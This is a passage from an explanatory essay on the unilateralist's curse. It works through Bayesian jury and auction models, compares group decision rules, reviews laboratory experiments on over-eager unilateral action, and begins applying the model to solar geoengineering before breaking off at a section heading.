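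In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (1998), Duggan and Martinelli allowed evidence to vary continuously in strength. In one of their examples, evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong but evidence of innocence can't. Suppose the strongest possible evidence of innocence favours innocence by three to one, and the two verdicts are equally likely to be right and equally bad if wrong. Their formulas then imply that a jury of any size will acquit a guilty defendant 42.3% of the time and convict an innocent one 19.2% of the time, the same rates as for a very large group of scientists with 75% reliable impressions. So the limit depends on how strong the evidence for acting can be, and strong evidence against acting doesn't remove it.

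The abstract of their 1998 paper said that under unanimity the chance of a mistake never goes to zero, however large the jury. The theorem needed an extra condition on the evidence, which yes-or-no signals meet but signals with normally distributed errors don't. Duggan and Martinelli corrected the claim in a 1999 revision of *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, noting that the chance of a mistake may go to zero without the condition.

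A similar result was already known in auction theory. Milgrom (1979), in *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, proved that the winning bid approaches an object's true value as the number of bidders grows if and only if their information meets a certain condition. If the object has only two possible values, bidders must be able to receive evidence that favours the higher value by any factor, however large. Martinelli (2002), in *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, found that large unanimous juries need an equivalent condition to reach the right verdict.

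Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition. Suppose an initiative's true value is either +1 (good) or −1 (harmful), and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. An estimate is then about 5 times as likely to exceed a bar of 0 if the initiative is good as if it is harmful. The ratio rises to 22 at a bar of 1, 118 at 2 and about 720 at 3. A large group can therefore set a bar that at least one member's estimate will almost certainly exceed if the initiative is good, but that almost certainly none will exceed if it is harmful.

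The table compares three kinds of evidence, each with its best common strategy. In the first row, the scientists know only whether their estimate is positive, which makes them 84% reliable. In the other two rows, they know its size and use the best common bar.

| Evidence | 15 actors: −1 goes ahead | 15 actors: +1 is missed | 100 actors: −1 goes ahead | 100 actors: +1 is missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
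| Yes or no | 32% | 11% | 32% | 13% |
| Normal errors | 4% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Student's t errors, three degrees of freedom | 16% | 2% | 32% | 5% |

The first two rows describe people with the same judgment, but those in the second row can tell a strong impression from a weak one.

Martinelli gives an example in which error rates may fall toward zero reasonably fast as the number of actors grows. With normal errors they fall rather slowly, and it takes a thousand actors to bring the two rates down to about 0.4% and 0.1%. A majority vote among fifteen scientists would get either kind of initiative wrong only 0.09% of the time, so it does better than a thousand actors using a perfectly chosen bar.

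With heavy-tailed errors, a bar becomes less effective as the group grows. To prevent false alarms among a hundred people, it has to be so high that estimates exceed it mostly because of extreme errors, which are almost as common for harmful initiatives as for good ones. In the limit, the group does no better than a coin toss. It could do better by ignoring the highest estimates. With Student's t errors, an estimate of about 1.4 is the strongest evidence for +1 over −1, favouring it by 34 to 1, and higher estimates are weaker evidence. But even if a very large group acts only on estimates close to 1.4, and sets that range as well as possible, it still goes ahead with the harmful initiative 10% of the time and misses the good one 2.6% of the time.

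## From the chance of action to the expected loss

With a single actor, a moderately harmful initiative has a larger expected loss than a nearly harmless or a disastrous one. More actors change which initiatives cost the most. Bostrom and colleagues give the formula for any number of actors in a note to their 2013 working paper. Under the naive rule, an initiative contributes on average

V* × [1 − F(−V*)^N].

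For a harmful initiative this number is negative, and its size is the expected loss. With σ = 1:

| True value | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

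With one actor, the expected loss is largest for an initiative with a true value of about −0.75, where it is 0.17. With five actors, the largest expected loss is 0.58, at a true value near −1, and with twenty it is 1.14, at a true value near −1.4. So extra actors raise the expected loss and shift its peak towards worse initiatives.

The peak moves because making an initiative slightly worse increases the damage it would do but lowers the chance that anyone undertakes it. At the peak, a 1% increase in harm cuts that chance by 1%, so the two effects cancel. In a large group, somebody almost always undertakes a mildly harmful initiative. Making the initiative worse hardly lowers the chance of action at first, so the expected loss keeps growing with the harm.

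If the noise σ doubles, the largest expected loss also doubles, and it comes from an initiative twice as harmful. Heavy-tailed errors lower this peak but increase the expected loss from very harmful initiatives. With twenty actors and Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom, the peak falls to about 0.88, but the expected loss from an initiative worth −3 is 0.39 instead of 0.08. For an initiative worth −5, it is 0.16, compared with almost zero under normal errors.

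### The average over many initiatives

A group's overall payoff depends on the prior, since good initiatives may make up for harmful ones. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half of all initiatives are good. A group with perfect knowledge would undertake only the good ones, and its average payoff would be 0.399 per initiative considered, counting rejected initiatives as zero.

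For naive actors with a noise of 1, there is a shortcut to the answer. Undertaking everything would earn zero on average, so the group's payoff is the net harm it avoids through the initiatives that nobody undertakes. Nobody acts when −V is larger than all N errors. But −V and the errors are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so −V is the largest of them with probability 1/(N + 1). When it is, its average size is the average highest of N + 1 draws. Therefore

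average payoff = (average highest of N + 1 draws) / (N + 1).

This gives 0.564/2 = 0.282 for one actor, 0.846/3 = 0.282 for two, 1.267/6 = 0.211 for five and 1.889/21 = 0.090 for twenty. The payoff falls towards zero in large groups because each added actor raises the denominator by one, while the average highest draw grows slowly.

A group of five naive actors undertakes five sixths of all initiatives, and a group of twenty undertakes 95%. Compared with perfect knowledge, the group of five loses 0.187 by undertaking harmful initiatives and only 0.0005 by missing good ones.

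Moving the mean of the prior from −1 to +1 raises the share of good initiatives from 16% to 84%.

| Prior mean | 1 actor | 2 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors | Perfect knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| +1 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

When most initiatives are bad, even a lone naive actor does slightly worse than someone who never acts, and each additional actor increases the expected loss. But twenty naive actors do better than one when most initiatives are good.

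### What one more actor adds

An extra actor changes the outcome only if all N existing actors refrain and the newcomer goes ahead. On average this adds

E[V × F(−V)^N × (1 − F(−V))],

where E denotes the average over the prior.

Adding a second actor makes N = 1. He changes the outcome only when he acts and the first actor does not. If errors are symmetric, this is as likely for an initiative worth +1 as for one worth −1 (13.3% in both cases, with σ = 1). If the prior is also symmetric around zero, the expected gain from the good initiatives he rescues exactly equals the expected loss from the harmful ones he lets through. With the standard normal prior, both are 0.044.

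Adding a third actor changes the outcome only if the other two refrain, which is more likely when the initiative is bad. The third actor changes the outcome 11.2% of the time if the initiative is worth −1 and 2.1% of the time if it is worth +1. Under the same balanced prior, adding this actor lowers the average payoff by 0.025.

If the prior mean is −1, adding even a second actor lowers the payoff by 0.057. If the mean is +1, adding a second actor raises it by the same amount.

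Sah and Stiglitz derived the two-actor result in 1985 by asking what to do with projects on which two managers disagree. If such projects are worth accepting on average, either manager should be able to accept one alone; otherwise, both should have to approve.

By the same reasoning, whether another actor helps depends on the ratio of good to harmful initiatives, weighted by how common they are and how much they matter. If each actor is right 84% of the time, a second actor helps when this ratio is above 1, a third when it is above 5.3, a fourth when it is above 28, and a fifth when it is above 149.

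### Other ways for five people to decide

Bostrom and colleagues plot the payoff at each true value for several decision rules with five actors. Averaging a rule's curve over a prior gives its expected payoff. The table shows these averages for three priors and adds a rule that requires everyone's approval.

| Rule | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may act | −0.22 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
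| One designated actor decides | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Majority vote | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Act on the average estimate | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| All five must agree | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

With a balanced prior, a majority vote recovers three quarters of what the group loses by letting any member act alone. Averaging the estimates does slightly better because a vote ignores the size of each estimate. The best shared threshold for acting yields 0.33 without any communication. Shared errors would reduce the advantage of voting and averaging.

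When initiatives are equally likely to be good or harmful, requiring unanimity has the same low expected value as letting anyone act, because it blocks good initiatives as often as the other rule lets harmful ones through. Otherwise, which rule is worse depends on the share of initiatives that are good. Letting anyone act does better than leaving the decision to a single designated actor once about two thirds of initiatives are good.

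Sah and Stiglitz proved in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that requiring a simple majority is best when good and harmful projects carry equal weight and the two kinds of mistake are equally likely. A worse mix of projects calls for more approvals. But with five voters who are each right 84% of the time, three approvals remain best unless one kind of project outweighs the other by more than 5.3 to 1.

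Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, derived a similar rule for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. The countries in his model want different amounts of it, whereas actors in the curse differ only in their errors. If every country loses three times as much from a unit too much as from a unit too little, the best rule requires a three-quarters majority to increase the amount and only a quarter of the votes to reduce it.

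Voting and averaging only work if people can identify and talk to one another. A large group of American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines. The HIV scientists would find it harder to consult widely, because telling outsiders enough to vote could itself release the discovery.

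### Initiatives that others can undo

The true value of an initiative already includes whatever others can do to limit the damage. Making a harmful initiative easier to reverse therefore brings its true value closer to zero, though rarely all the way. Bostrom and colleagues mention that there could be a costly tug-of-war, in which one side keeps undoing what the other has done. In Weitzman's model, if everyone can freely reverse an action, the result is anarchy with no defined outcome, and if no one can reverse it, the most extreme country decides.

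Suppose five actors can each undertake an initiative whose true value is −1. If others become able to undo three quarters of the harm, the true value rises to −0.25. The chance that someone acts then rises from 58% to 92%, but the expected loss falls from 0.58 to 0.23.

For a much worse initiative, being able to undo part of the harm can raise the expected loss. If others can undo two thirds of the harm from an initiative worth −3, its value becomes −1. Almost anyone would have recognised the original harm, but somebody is likely to misjudge the smaller one, so the chance of action rises from 0.7% to 58% and the expected loss from 0.02 to 0.58.

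This result assumes that the noise stays the same. If the actors disagreed mainly about the harm that others can now undo, the noise in their estimates should shrink too. When harm and noise both fall by two thirds, the chance of action stays at 0.7% and the loss drops to 0.007. So a safeguard helps most when it limits the worst possible harm, because that also limits how far off anyone's estimate can be.

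Reversal is most useful if it removes harmful initiatives and leaves good ones alone. In Armstrong's malaria drug example, later trials can screen out a dangerous molecule without stopping a useful one. Suppose the prior is balanced, actors judge initiatives as before, and others then undo part of the harm from the bad ones. Letting any of five people act does better than designating a single actor if others undo more than 55% of the harm, and better than taking a majority vote if they undo more than 86%.

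These figures support the remark in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* that the freedom to act alone can do more good than harm when its downsides are fairly small and easy to reverse. They also show how fully the harm must be reversed for that freedom to be better than a vote.

### Does history favour acting alone?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in these situations would act alone less often, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They concede that a "backtest" on history might not support it, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries were hostile to what they did.

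In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues gave a harder example. Their principle could seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called such implications embarrassing. The 2016 article omits Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers.

David Hornbein argues the point in *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, an April 2020 forum post. Besides Semmelweis and Tubman, his examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack. He argues that plenty of forces already hold people back, including the habit of conforming, loyalty to friends, and punishments ranging from execution to lost funding. He thinks the most important is that better ways of doing things are hard to find.

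*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that a general principle of conformity would only add to the drag. The paper accepts that some areas, such as the sharing of weapons technology, call for special caution, but argues that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an initiative should point to specific harms.

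In the model's terms, Hornbein could be right because the prior is favourable or because existing inhibitions are strong. These explanations need very different amounts of evidence.

Letting any one of five unbiased people act alone does better than a majority vote among them only when the prior mean is above about 1.4, so that more than 92% of initiatives are good. With a prior mean of +1, 84% are good, and the majority vote still does slightly better. The others' refusals are evidence against an initiative. Under a balanced prior, an initiative that one person favours and four reject is worth −0.64 on average, and about one in nine such initiatives is good. With a prior mean of +1, they still average −0.37.

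Those figures depend on the errors being independent. If the four all rejected the idea because they trusted the same authority, as many of Galileo's opponents probably did, their refusals are much weaker evidence against it.

The case for letting individuals act alone is stronger when the whole group is too pessimistic. If good and harmful initiatives are equally common and all five actors underrate every initiative by 1.13, letting any one of them act has an expected value of 0.33, because the pessimism has the same effect as setting the best threshold for acting. A majority vote has an expected value of only 0.21, because the voters are too pessimistic as well. Shared pessimism of about 0.6 is enough to make acting alone better than voting, and a group strongly attached to received opinion could easily be that pessimistic.

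The effect of a secret ballot depends on whether people are inhibited in their judgment or only in what they dare to do. Someone who privately favours an initiative but fears punishment can still vote for it in secret. If only fear holds the five back, a secret vote yields 0.35, more than they could get from acting alone at any common level of fear.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm. It may have offset an excess of deference, or humanity may have been lucky. They anticipate the objection that humanity was unlikely to stay lucky through so many separate gambles. They answer that if the results of scientific and technical ventures depend on common causes, centuries of innovation may amount to one large gamble that happened to turn out well.

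These two explanations lead to different advice. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting deference, the advice depends on how much deference is left. Suppose five people with a balanced prior already behave as though they had a bar of 2. They gain 0.26, but if they then raise that bar by 1.13, the amount that would suit people with no inhibitions, they gain only 0.09. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science has lost much of its old deference, whereas Hornbein thinks the inhibitions will last as long as the human condition.

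Some of the famous cases may not fit the model. In another note, Bostrom and colleagues say it's unclear how many others could have done what Galileo did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* raises a similar doubt about Ellsberg, because many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

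Ellsberg's case also shows that the outcome of a vote depends on who gets to vote. The people most likely to welcome the leak, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, had no access to the papers and couldn't vote on releasing them without first learning what was in them. For cases like this, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. Such an imagined vote might have favoured the leak, but the would-be leaker has to guess the result.

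Lists of heroes can't settle the disagreement, because the people who compile them choose cases after seeing the outcomes. A fair test would start from initiatives that most capable people declined and one person undertook, including forgotten failures. Defenders of acting alone would need to show that these initiatives turned out well on average, or that the people who declined had consistently predicted worse results than occurred. Defenders of restraint would need to show that the initiatives turned out badly on average, and that people are now less reluctant to act alone than would be best.

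Even a good record might be a poor guide to new technologies. Another reader of Hornbein's post argues that earlier inventors mostly affected when a technology arrived, while some inventions now could end human history or secure humanity's future. A different reader answers that people in every age could have said the same. Past cases can't fully resolve this, since a catastrophe of that kind would have left nobody to record it.

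## Whether people act as the model assumes

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that people already tend to defer to others, while the central result of Bostrom and colleagues applies to people who act only on their own judgment. One way to test which description fits better is to vary how many people can act. People who reason well would set a higher threshold for acting in a larger group, whereas those who rely only on their own judgment would keep the same threshold.

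Lewis and colleagues studied the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with 847. They had laypeople play economic games for money, and gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Everyone who could impose an event on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

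Overall, people imposed too often. They went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and this sometimes stopped them from imposing events that looked desirable.

The scenario studies and the games have different weaknesses. The professionals in the scenario studies make consequential decisions at work, but they lose nothing if they answer a question about a scenario wrongly. The players in the games had real money at stake, though only a little, and the games have a correct answer.

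### A game with two boxes

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from July 2025, reconstructs the game in Lewis and colleagues' fifth experiment. One of two boxes, A or B, holds a reward, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Each group member receives a private signal that names a box and has a strength between 51 and 100, the percentage chance that the signal is correct. A signal of "B, 80" means that B has an 80% chance of holding the reward.

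Before seeing her signal, each player sets a threshold for how strong a signal for B must be for her to impose B. If any player's signal for B reaches her threshold, the whole group has to open B. Otherwise it opens A. Opening B corresponds to the initiative in the model. The threshold here is a level of confidence instead of an estimated value, so the naive rule sets it at 50%.

The best bar follows from the rules of the game. Write t for the bar as a fraction, and treat signal strength as continuous between 0.5 and 1. If A is the right box, a player wrongly imposes B with probability (1 − t)². If B is right, she imposes it with probability 1 − t². When her own signal is exactly at the bar, the odds that B is right are t/(1 − t). Her choice matters only if the other N − 1 players refrain, and each of them is t/(2 − t) times as likely to refrain when B is right as when A is. At the best bar,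 her signal and their refusals cancel out:

t/(1 − t) × [t/(2 − t)]^(N−1) = 1.

The solution is exactly two thirds for two players and rises steadily as the group gets larger. Baldava's formula for the best bar gives values within about one percentage point of these solutions.

Baldava also uses Lewis and colleagues' data to approximate the bars that people set. With a reward of one cent, the average bar is 75.8% in a group of three and rises by only 0.025 points with each extra member. Individual bars have a standard deviation of 13.5 points. The table compares the best bar with Baldava's approximation and gives the calculated chance that the group opens B when the reward is in A.

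| Players | Best bar | People's average bar | B opened wrongly: best bar | B opened wrongly: people's bars | B opened wrongly: naive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 19% | 21% | 58% |
| 5 | 82% | 76% | 16% | 32% | 76% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 12% | 54% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 76% | 9% | 78% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% | 6% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These confidence thresholds come from a simulator's rounded fit, not from Lewis and colleagues' estimates, so the error rates calculated from them are rough, but the pattern is too large to depend on the details. People want to be about three quarters sure before they impose anything, so they don't follow the naive rule. But they want about the same confidence whether two other people could act or forty-nine.

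That habit is close to ideal in a group of three, but a group of ten would do better to let one member decide. A single player who follows her signal picks the wrong box 25% of the time, while ten players with these bars pick wrongly about 27% of the time, counting both kinds of mistake. With twenty players the error rate is 39%, compared with about 7% if all twenty used the best bar.

Differences between people make the problem worse. If all twenty players had a bar of exactly 76%, they would wrongly open B 69% of the time instead of 78%. The extra nine points come from the players with the lowest bars.

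### Reluctance to be the one responsible

According to Lewis and colleagues, the tendency to impose on weak grounds usually outweighs the reluctance to take responsibility. The exception is when only a few people can impose and they know that the stakes are high, in which case this reluctance reduces the excess of action.

Good reasoning alone doesn't explain this caution in the two-box game. The best bar is the same for any reward, because a larger reward increases the loss from both kinds of mistake in the same proportion. But in Baldava's approximation, raising the reward from one cent to one dollar raises people's average bar by 4.4 points. In a group of three, this takes them past the best bar, to about 80%. They wrongly open B less often (16% of the time instead of 21%) but wrongly leave it shut more often (28% instead of 21%). The higher stakes therefore reduce harmful action without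 improving the group's decisions overall.

In a group of twenty, the same 4.4 points are far too few, lowering the chance of wrongly opening B only from 78% to 67%.

Group size may also weaken the fear of sole responsibility. Suppose the reward is in A and one player wrongly imposes B. With the one-cent bars, the chance that nobody else did the same is 86% in a group of three, 24% in a group of twenty and 3% in a group of fifty. A player in a large group who makes this mistake can expect that someone else made it too. If what people dislike is being the only one to blame, the feeling is strongest in small groups, where the curse is mildest, and fades as the curse gets worse. This would fit Lewis and colleagues' finding that it helps when few people can act.

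Other research suggests that the reluctance comes from lower confidence. *Deciding for others alters metacognition, leading to responsibility aversion* reports that people become less confident in their decisions when they are responsible for somebody else. (Metacognition is a person's judgment of her own judgment.) In the two-box game, a player who treats an 80% signal as a 75% signal behaves as if she had raised her bar for acting. Lower confidence could therefore make people more cautious even if nobody would blame them.

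Reluctance can also lead people to involve others before they act. *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* (2019) argues that people make decisions jointly partly to feel less individually responsible, and that research has neglected this motive by focusing on accuracy. This motive could reduce the unilateralist's curse more than a higher threshold for acting would, because a scientist who asks her colleagues to share the blame for publishing will also hear whether they think she should publish.

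Governments may show a similar pattern. In a review in *Interdependence*, Kevin Lewis (2025) describes a model by the political scientist Patrick Hulme in which American presidents fear being blamed for a lost war. The model suggests that they risk full-scale war only when Congress has formally authorised it and so shares the responsibility, but often start smaller interventions alone. A president facing a domestic rival is far from the selfless actor assumed in the unilateralist's curse model, but the cases are similar in that high stakes and clear blame push a decision-maker to ask others first, while smaller actions can go ahead without that step.

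This suggests that responsibility aversion protects best where one identifiable person would cause a visible disaster. It should protect much less against harm that appears slowly or that nobody can trace to the person who caused it, such as harm from an anonymous leak.

### Auctions with more bidders

Experimenters had already asked the same question about auctions. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, had business students in Boston bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8, which the students didn't know. Thaler recounts that their estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, so the typical winner lost about two dollars.

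The result is a real example of the mathematical point that a lean towards pessimism doesn't protect a group if its estimates vary widely enough. Bazerman and Samuelson found that the winner's losses depend on how uncertain people are about an object's value and how many of them bid. These correspond to the noise and the number of actors in the unilateralist's curse, and both affect losses in the direction the theory predicts for people who don't correct for them.

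The students had no chance to learn, because they found out the true values only at the end. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, used bidders who had already taken part in such auctions. Each bidder received a private estimate that was equally likely to be anywhere within a known distance ε of the true value. The average highest error among N such estimates is

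ε × (N − 1)/(N + 1),

which is 0.6ε with four bidders and 0.75ε with seven. A bidder who wins should therefore assume a larger error when she has more rivals.

In groups of three or four, the experienced bidders made money, about 65% of what they would have earned in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and lost money on average. If they had understood why the winner tends to overpay, they would have bid more carefully against more rivals. Instead, they seem to have learned by trial and error how far to lower their bids to avoid the curse in small auctions, and then kept to that amount in larger ones.

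Kagel and Levin also tried announcing the lowest private estimate to everyone. In small groups this raised the seller's revenue, as theory predicts for bidders who are already cautious. In large groups it lowered revenue, because learning that someone had a much lower estimate partly corrected the bidders' overoptimism.

Auctions are an imperfect guide to how people behave in the unilateralist's curse. A bidder wants to win, and having more rivals gives her a good reason to bid higher, since a low bid is less likely to succeed. An actor who cares only about the common good has no such reason, because she gains nothing by being the one who acts. Some of the aggressive bidding in large groups may therefore come from competition rather than from a failure to think about other people's estimates.

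In a later experiment by Samuelson and Bazerman, which Thaler also describes, one person bids for a company, with no rival bidders. The company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it is worth 50% more to the bidder. The owner knows its value and accepts any bid that covers it. Most people bid between 50 and 75, reasoning that the company is worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to them. But the owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth less than 60 to him, or 30 on average. It is then worth an average of 45 to the bidder, who loses 15. Similarly, any accepted bid loses a quarter of its amount on average. People make this mistake even without competitors, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

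Firms with a lot at stake may do better than students. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. However, researchers have reported winner's curses in oil leases, book publishing and the market for baseball players. A firm that bids for hundreds of tracts also regularly sees evidence of its mistakes, and may go bankrupt if it ignores them. A laboratory deciding for the first time whether to publish a dangerous discovery has neither this feedback nor the same financial pressure to learn from it.

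### Juries that must be unanimous

Experiments on unanimous juries come closer to the unilateralist's curse because the jurors share a goal instead of competing. As in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a vote to acquit corresponds to acting alone, and a juror whose own evidence points to innocence should sometimes hold back by voting to convict.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six. Each member saw one piece of evidence that was right 70% of the time, and the two verdicts were equally likely to be correct. The table shows how often members with evidence of innocence held back by voting to convict when the group could not talk first. The last three columns give the chance of acquitting a guilty defendant, which corresponds to a harmful initiative going ahead. They are calculated from these rates,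 assuming that everyone with evidence of guilt votes to convict, as nearly all did.

| Jurors | Held back: best rule | Held back: observed | Guilty acquitted: naive rule | Guilty acquitted: best rule | Guilty acquitted: observed behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 31% | 36% | 66% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% | 88% | 48% | 64% |

The participants did not follow the naive rule, under which nobody with evidence of innocence would ever vote to convict. Unlike the players in the two-box game, they became more cautious in the larger group, but their caution rose by only 12 percentage points, compared with 34 under the best rule. They were slightly too cautious in groups of three and not nearly cautious enough in groups of six.

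That shortfall also explains a result that contradicted the theory. In equilibrium, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant should have risen from 14% to 19% as the jury grew from three to six. Instead it fell, because a conviction needs every vote and the members of larger juries were too ready to vote to acquit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes the study as evidence that individuals respond to the strategic considerations of unanimity, although the theory predicts group decisions less well. The group finding matters more for the curse, because individuals can adjust in the right direction and still leave a large group far too likely to act when their shortfalls compound.

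The jurors may have adjusted more than the box players because they played many rounds in the same kind of group. The comparison is loose because no one has shown that the two games are equally hard to understand.

### Neglecting what other people's choices reveal

Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed a general model of this mistake in *Cursed Equilibrium*, in which people correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A scientist who makes this mistake may know that her colleagues will probably stay silent, but she treats their silence as though it had little to do with their opinion of the discovery.

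*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates the idea with a game about wallets. Alice and Bob each know how much is in their own wallet, and each amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. They bid for both wallets together, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Alice has $30 and expects Bob to have $50 on average, so she bids $80. If Bob reasons in the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30. When she wins, the wallets hold $45 on average and she pays $65 on average, so her average loss is $20. The paper reports that people in experiments bid much as Alice does.

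A number χ (chi), between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the neglect. When a person evaluates a choice, she gives weight χ to what she would expect if others' actions were unrelated to their information, and weight 1 − χ to the correct expectation. She is fully rational when χ = 0. At χ = 1 she ignores what others' actions reveal, so in the unilateralist's curse she follows the naive rule exactly. Bostrom and colleagues' model is therefore the most extreme case of Eyster and Rabin's.

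In the two-box game, the model gives a bar for every value of χ. When χ is one half, a player sets the same bar as a rational player would if half as many other people could act. When χ is higher, her bar never exceeds 1/(2χ), however large the group is. In a very large group, the correct part of her reasoning makes her almost certain that B is wrong if nobody else has imposed it, but she gives that part a weight of only 1 − χ. She therefore imposes B when χ times her own confidence in B is above one half.

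| Players | Rational (χ = 0) | χ = 1/2 | χ = 2/3 | Naive (χ = 1) | People's average bar (Baldava) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 62% | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 82% | 74% | 68% | 50% | 76% |
| 10 | 89% | 83% | 74% | 50% | 76% |
| 20 | 93% | 89% | 75% | 50% | 76% |

A χ of about two thirds gives nearly the right bar for groups of ten or twenty, but one that is much too low for groups of three or five. No single value of χ can keep the bar flat across group sizes, so neglect of others' information doesn't explain the behaviour by itself. Responsibility aversion that is strongest in small groups could explain the rest. A simpler possibility is that people follow a rule of thumb that being three-quarters sure is enough. Baldava's figures are too approximate to distinguish between these explanations.

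The explanations lead to different predictions about what would help. If people don't consider what others' silence implies, pointing out that nobody else has acted, and why, should make them more careful. If they fear blame, anonymity should make them less careful. Someone who relies on a fixed rule of thumb may respond to neither.

### From known odds to rare decisions

Players in the two-box game are told the prior probability that B is right, how reliable their own signal is, and how many people could impose. A scientist with a dangerous discovery knows none of these. If people hardly react to group size when they are told it, they will probably react even less when they have to think of it themselves. The games may therefore overstate how careful people are in this respect.

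The games also leave out restraints. A player can't lose her job or her colleagues' respect, and she can't ask anyone for advice. The inhibitions that Hornbein lists, such as loyalty to friends and the threat of punishment, are mostly absent by design. Lewis and colleagues' results therefore count only partly against Hornbein's view. The games show that people's private reasoning doesn't correct for the curse, but they don't test whether laws, professions and social pressure do.

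Stakes are the hardest feature to reproduce in an experiment. Choices over a cent or a dollar give little evidence of how people would make a decision that could affect millions of lives. With stakes that high, fear of responsibility might stop almost anyone from acting. Or an actor might feel just as responsible for doing nothing, for example if they believed that publication was the only way to get a vaccine in time. In the two-box game, nobody has to impose A, so inaction is always blameless, but real initiatives don't always have such a default.

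Players in the games are also more alike than real actors are. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that people tend to overrate their own ideas and that actors differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Unlike a player who receives a signal from the experimenter, a real actor may have spent years on a proposal and become attached to it. The people most likely to act alone would then be those who take more risks than average and think most highly of their own plans.

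Average behaviour in an experiment may not predict what happens in a large group, where the outcome depends on the least cautious person able to act. A small experiment may not include anyone like that. Lewis and colleagues' eight experiments had about 190 participants each on average. Suppose one person in a thousand would act on almost any favourable impression. A random sample of 190 people has only a 17% chance of including such a person, and a sample the size of all eight experiments combined (1,518 people) still has a 22% chance of including none. A group of ten thousand people who could all release the same file would include about ten such people.

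## Estimating the model's quantities for solar geoengineering

Outside the laboratory, the model's quantities have to be estimated, and Bostrom and colleagues give an example where this is partly possible. They imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost 1°C.

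The method, called stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions. Weitzman notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Doing the same deliberately could thin the ozone layer and change regional weather, and the oceans would keep acidifying because the method does not remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Whether the true value is negative depends on the programme. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, examine one that would cool the planet by 1°C by 2050. Temperatures would fall by about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice as fast as they are now rising, which Horton and colleagues don't regard as sensible. It is reasonable to assume that such a programme has a negative true value. A slower or smaller one might do good on balance, and the curse would then do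 little damage.

### How many could act

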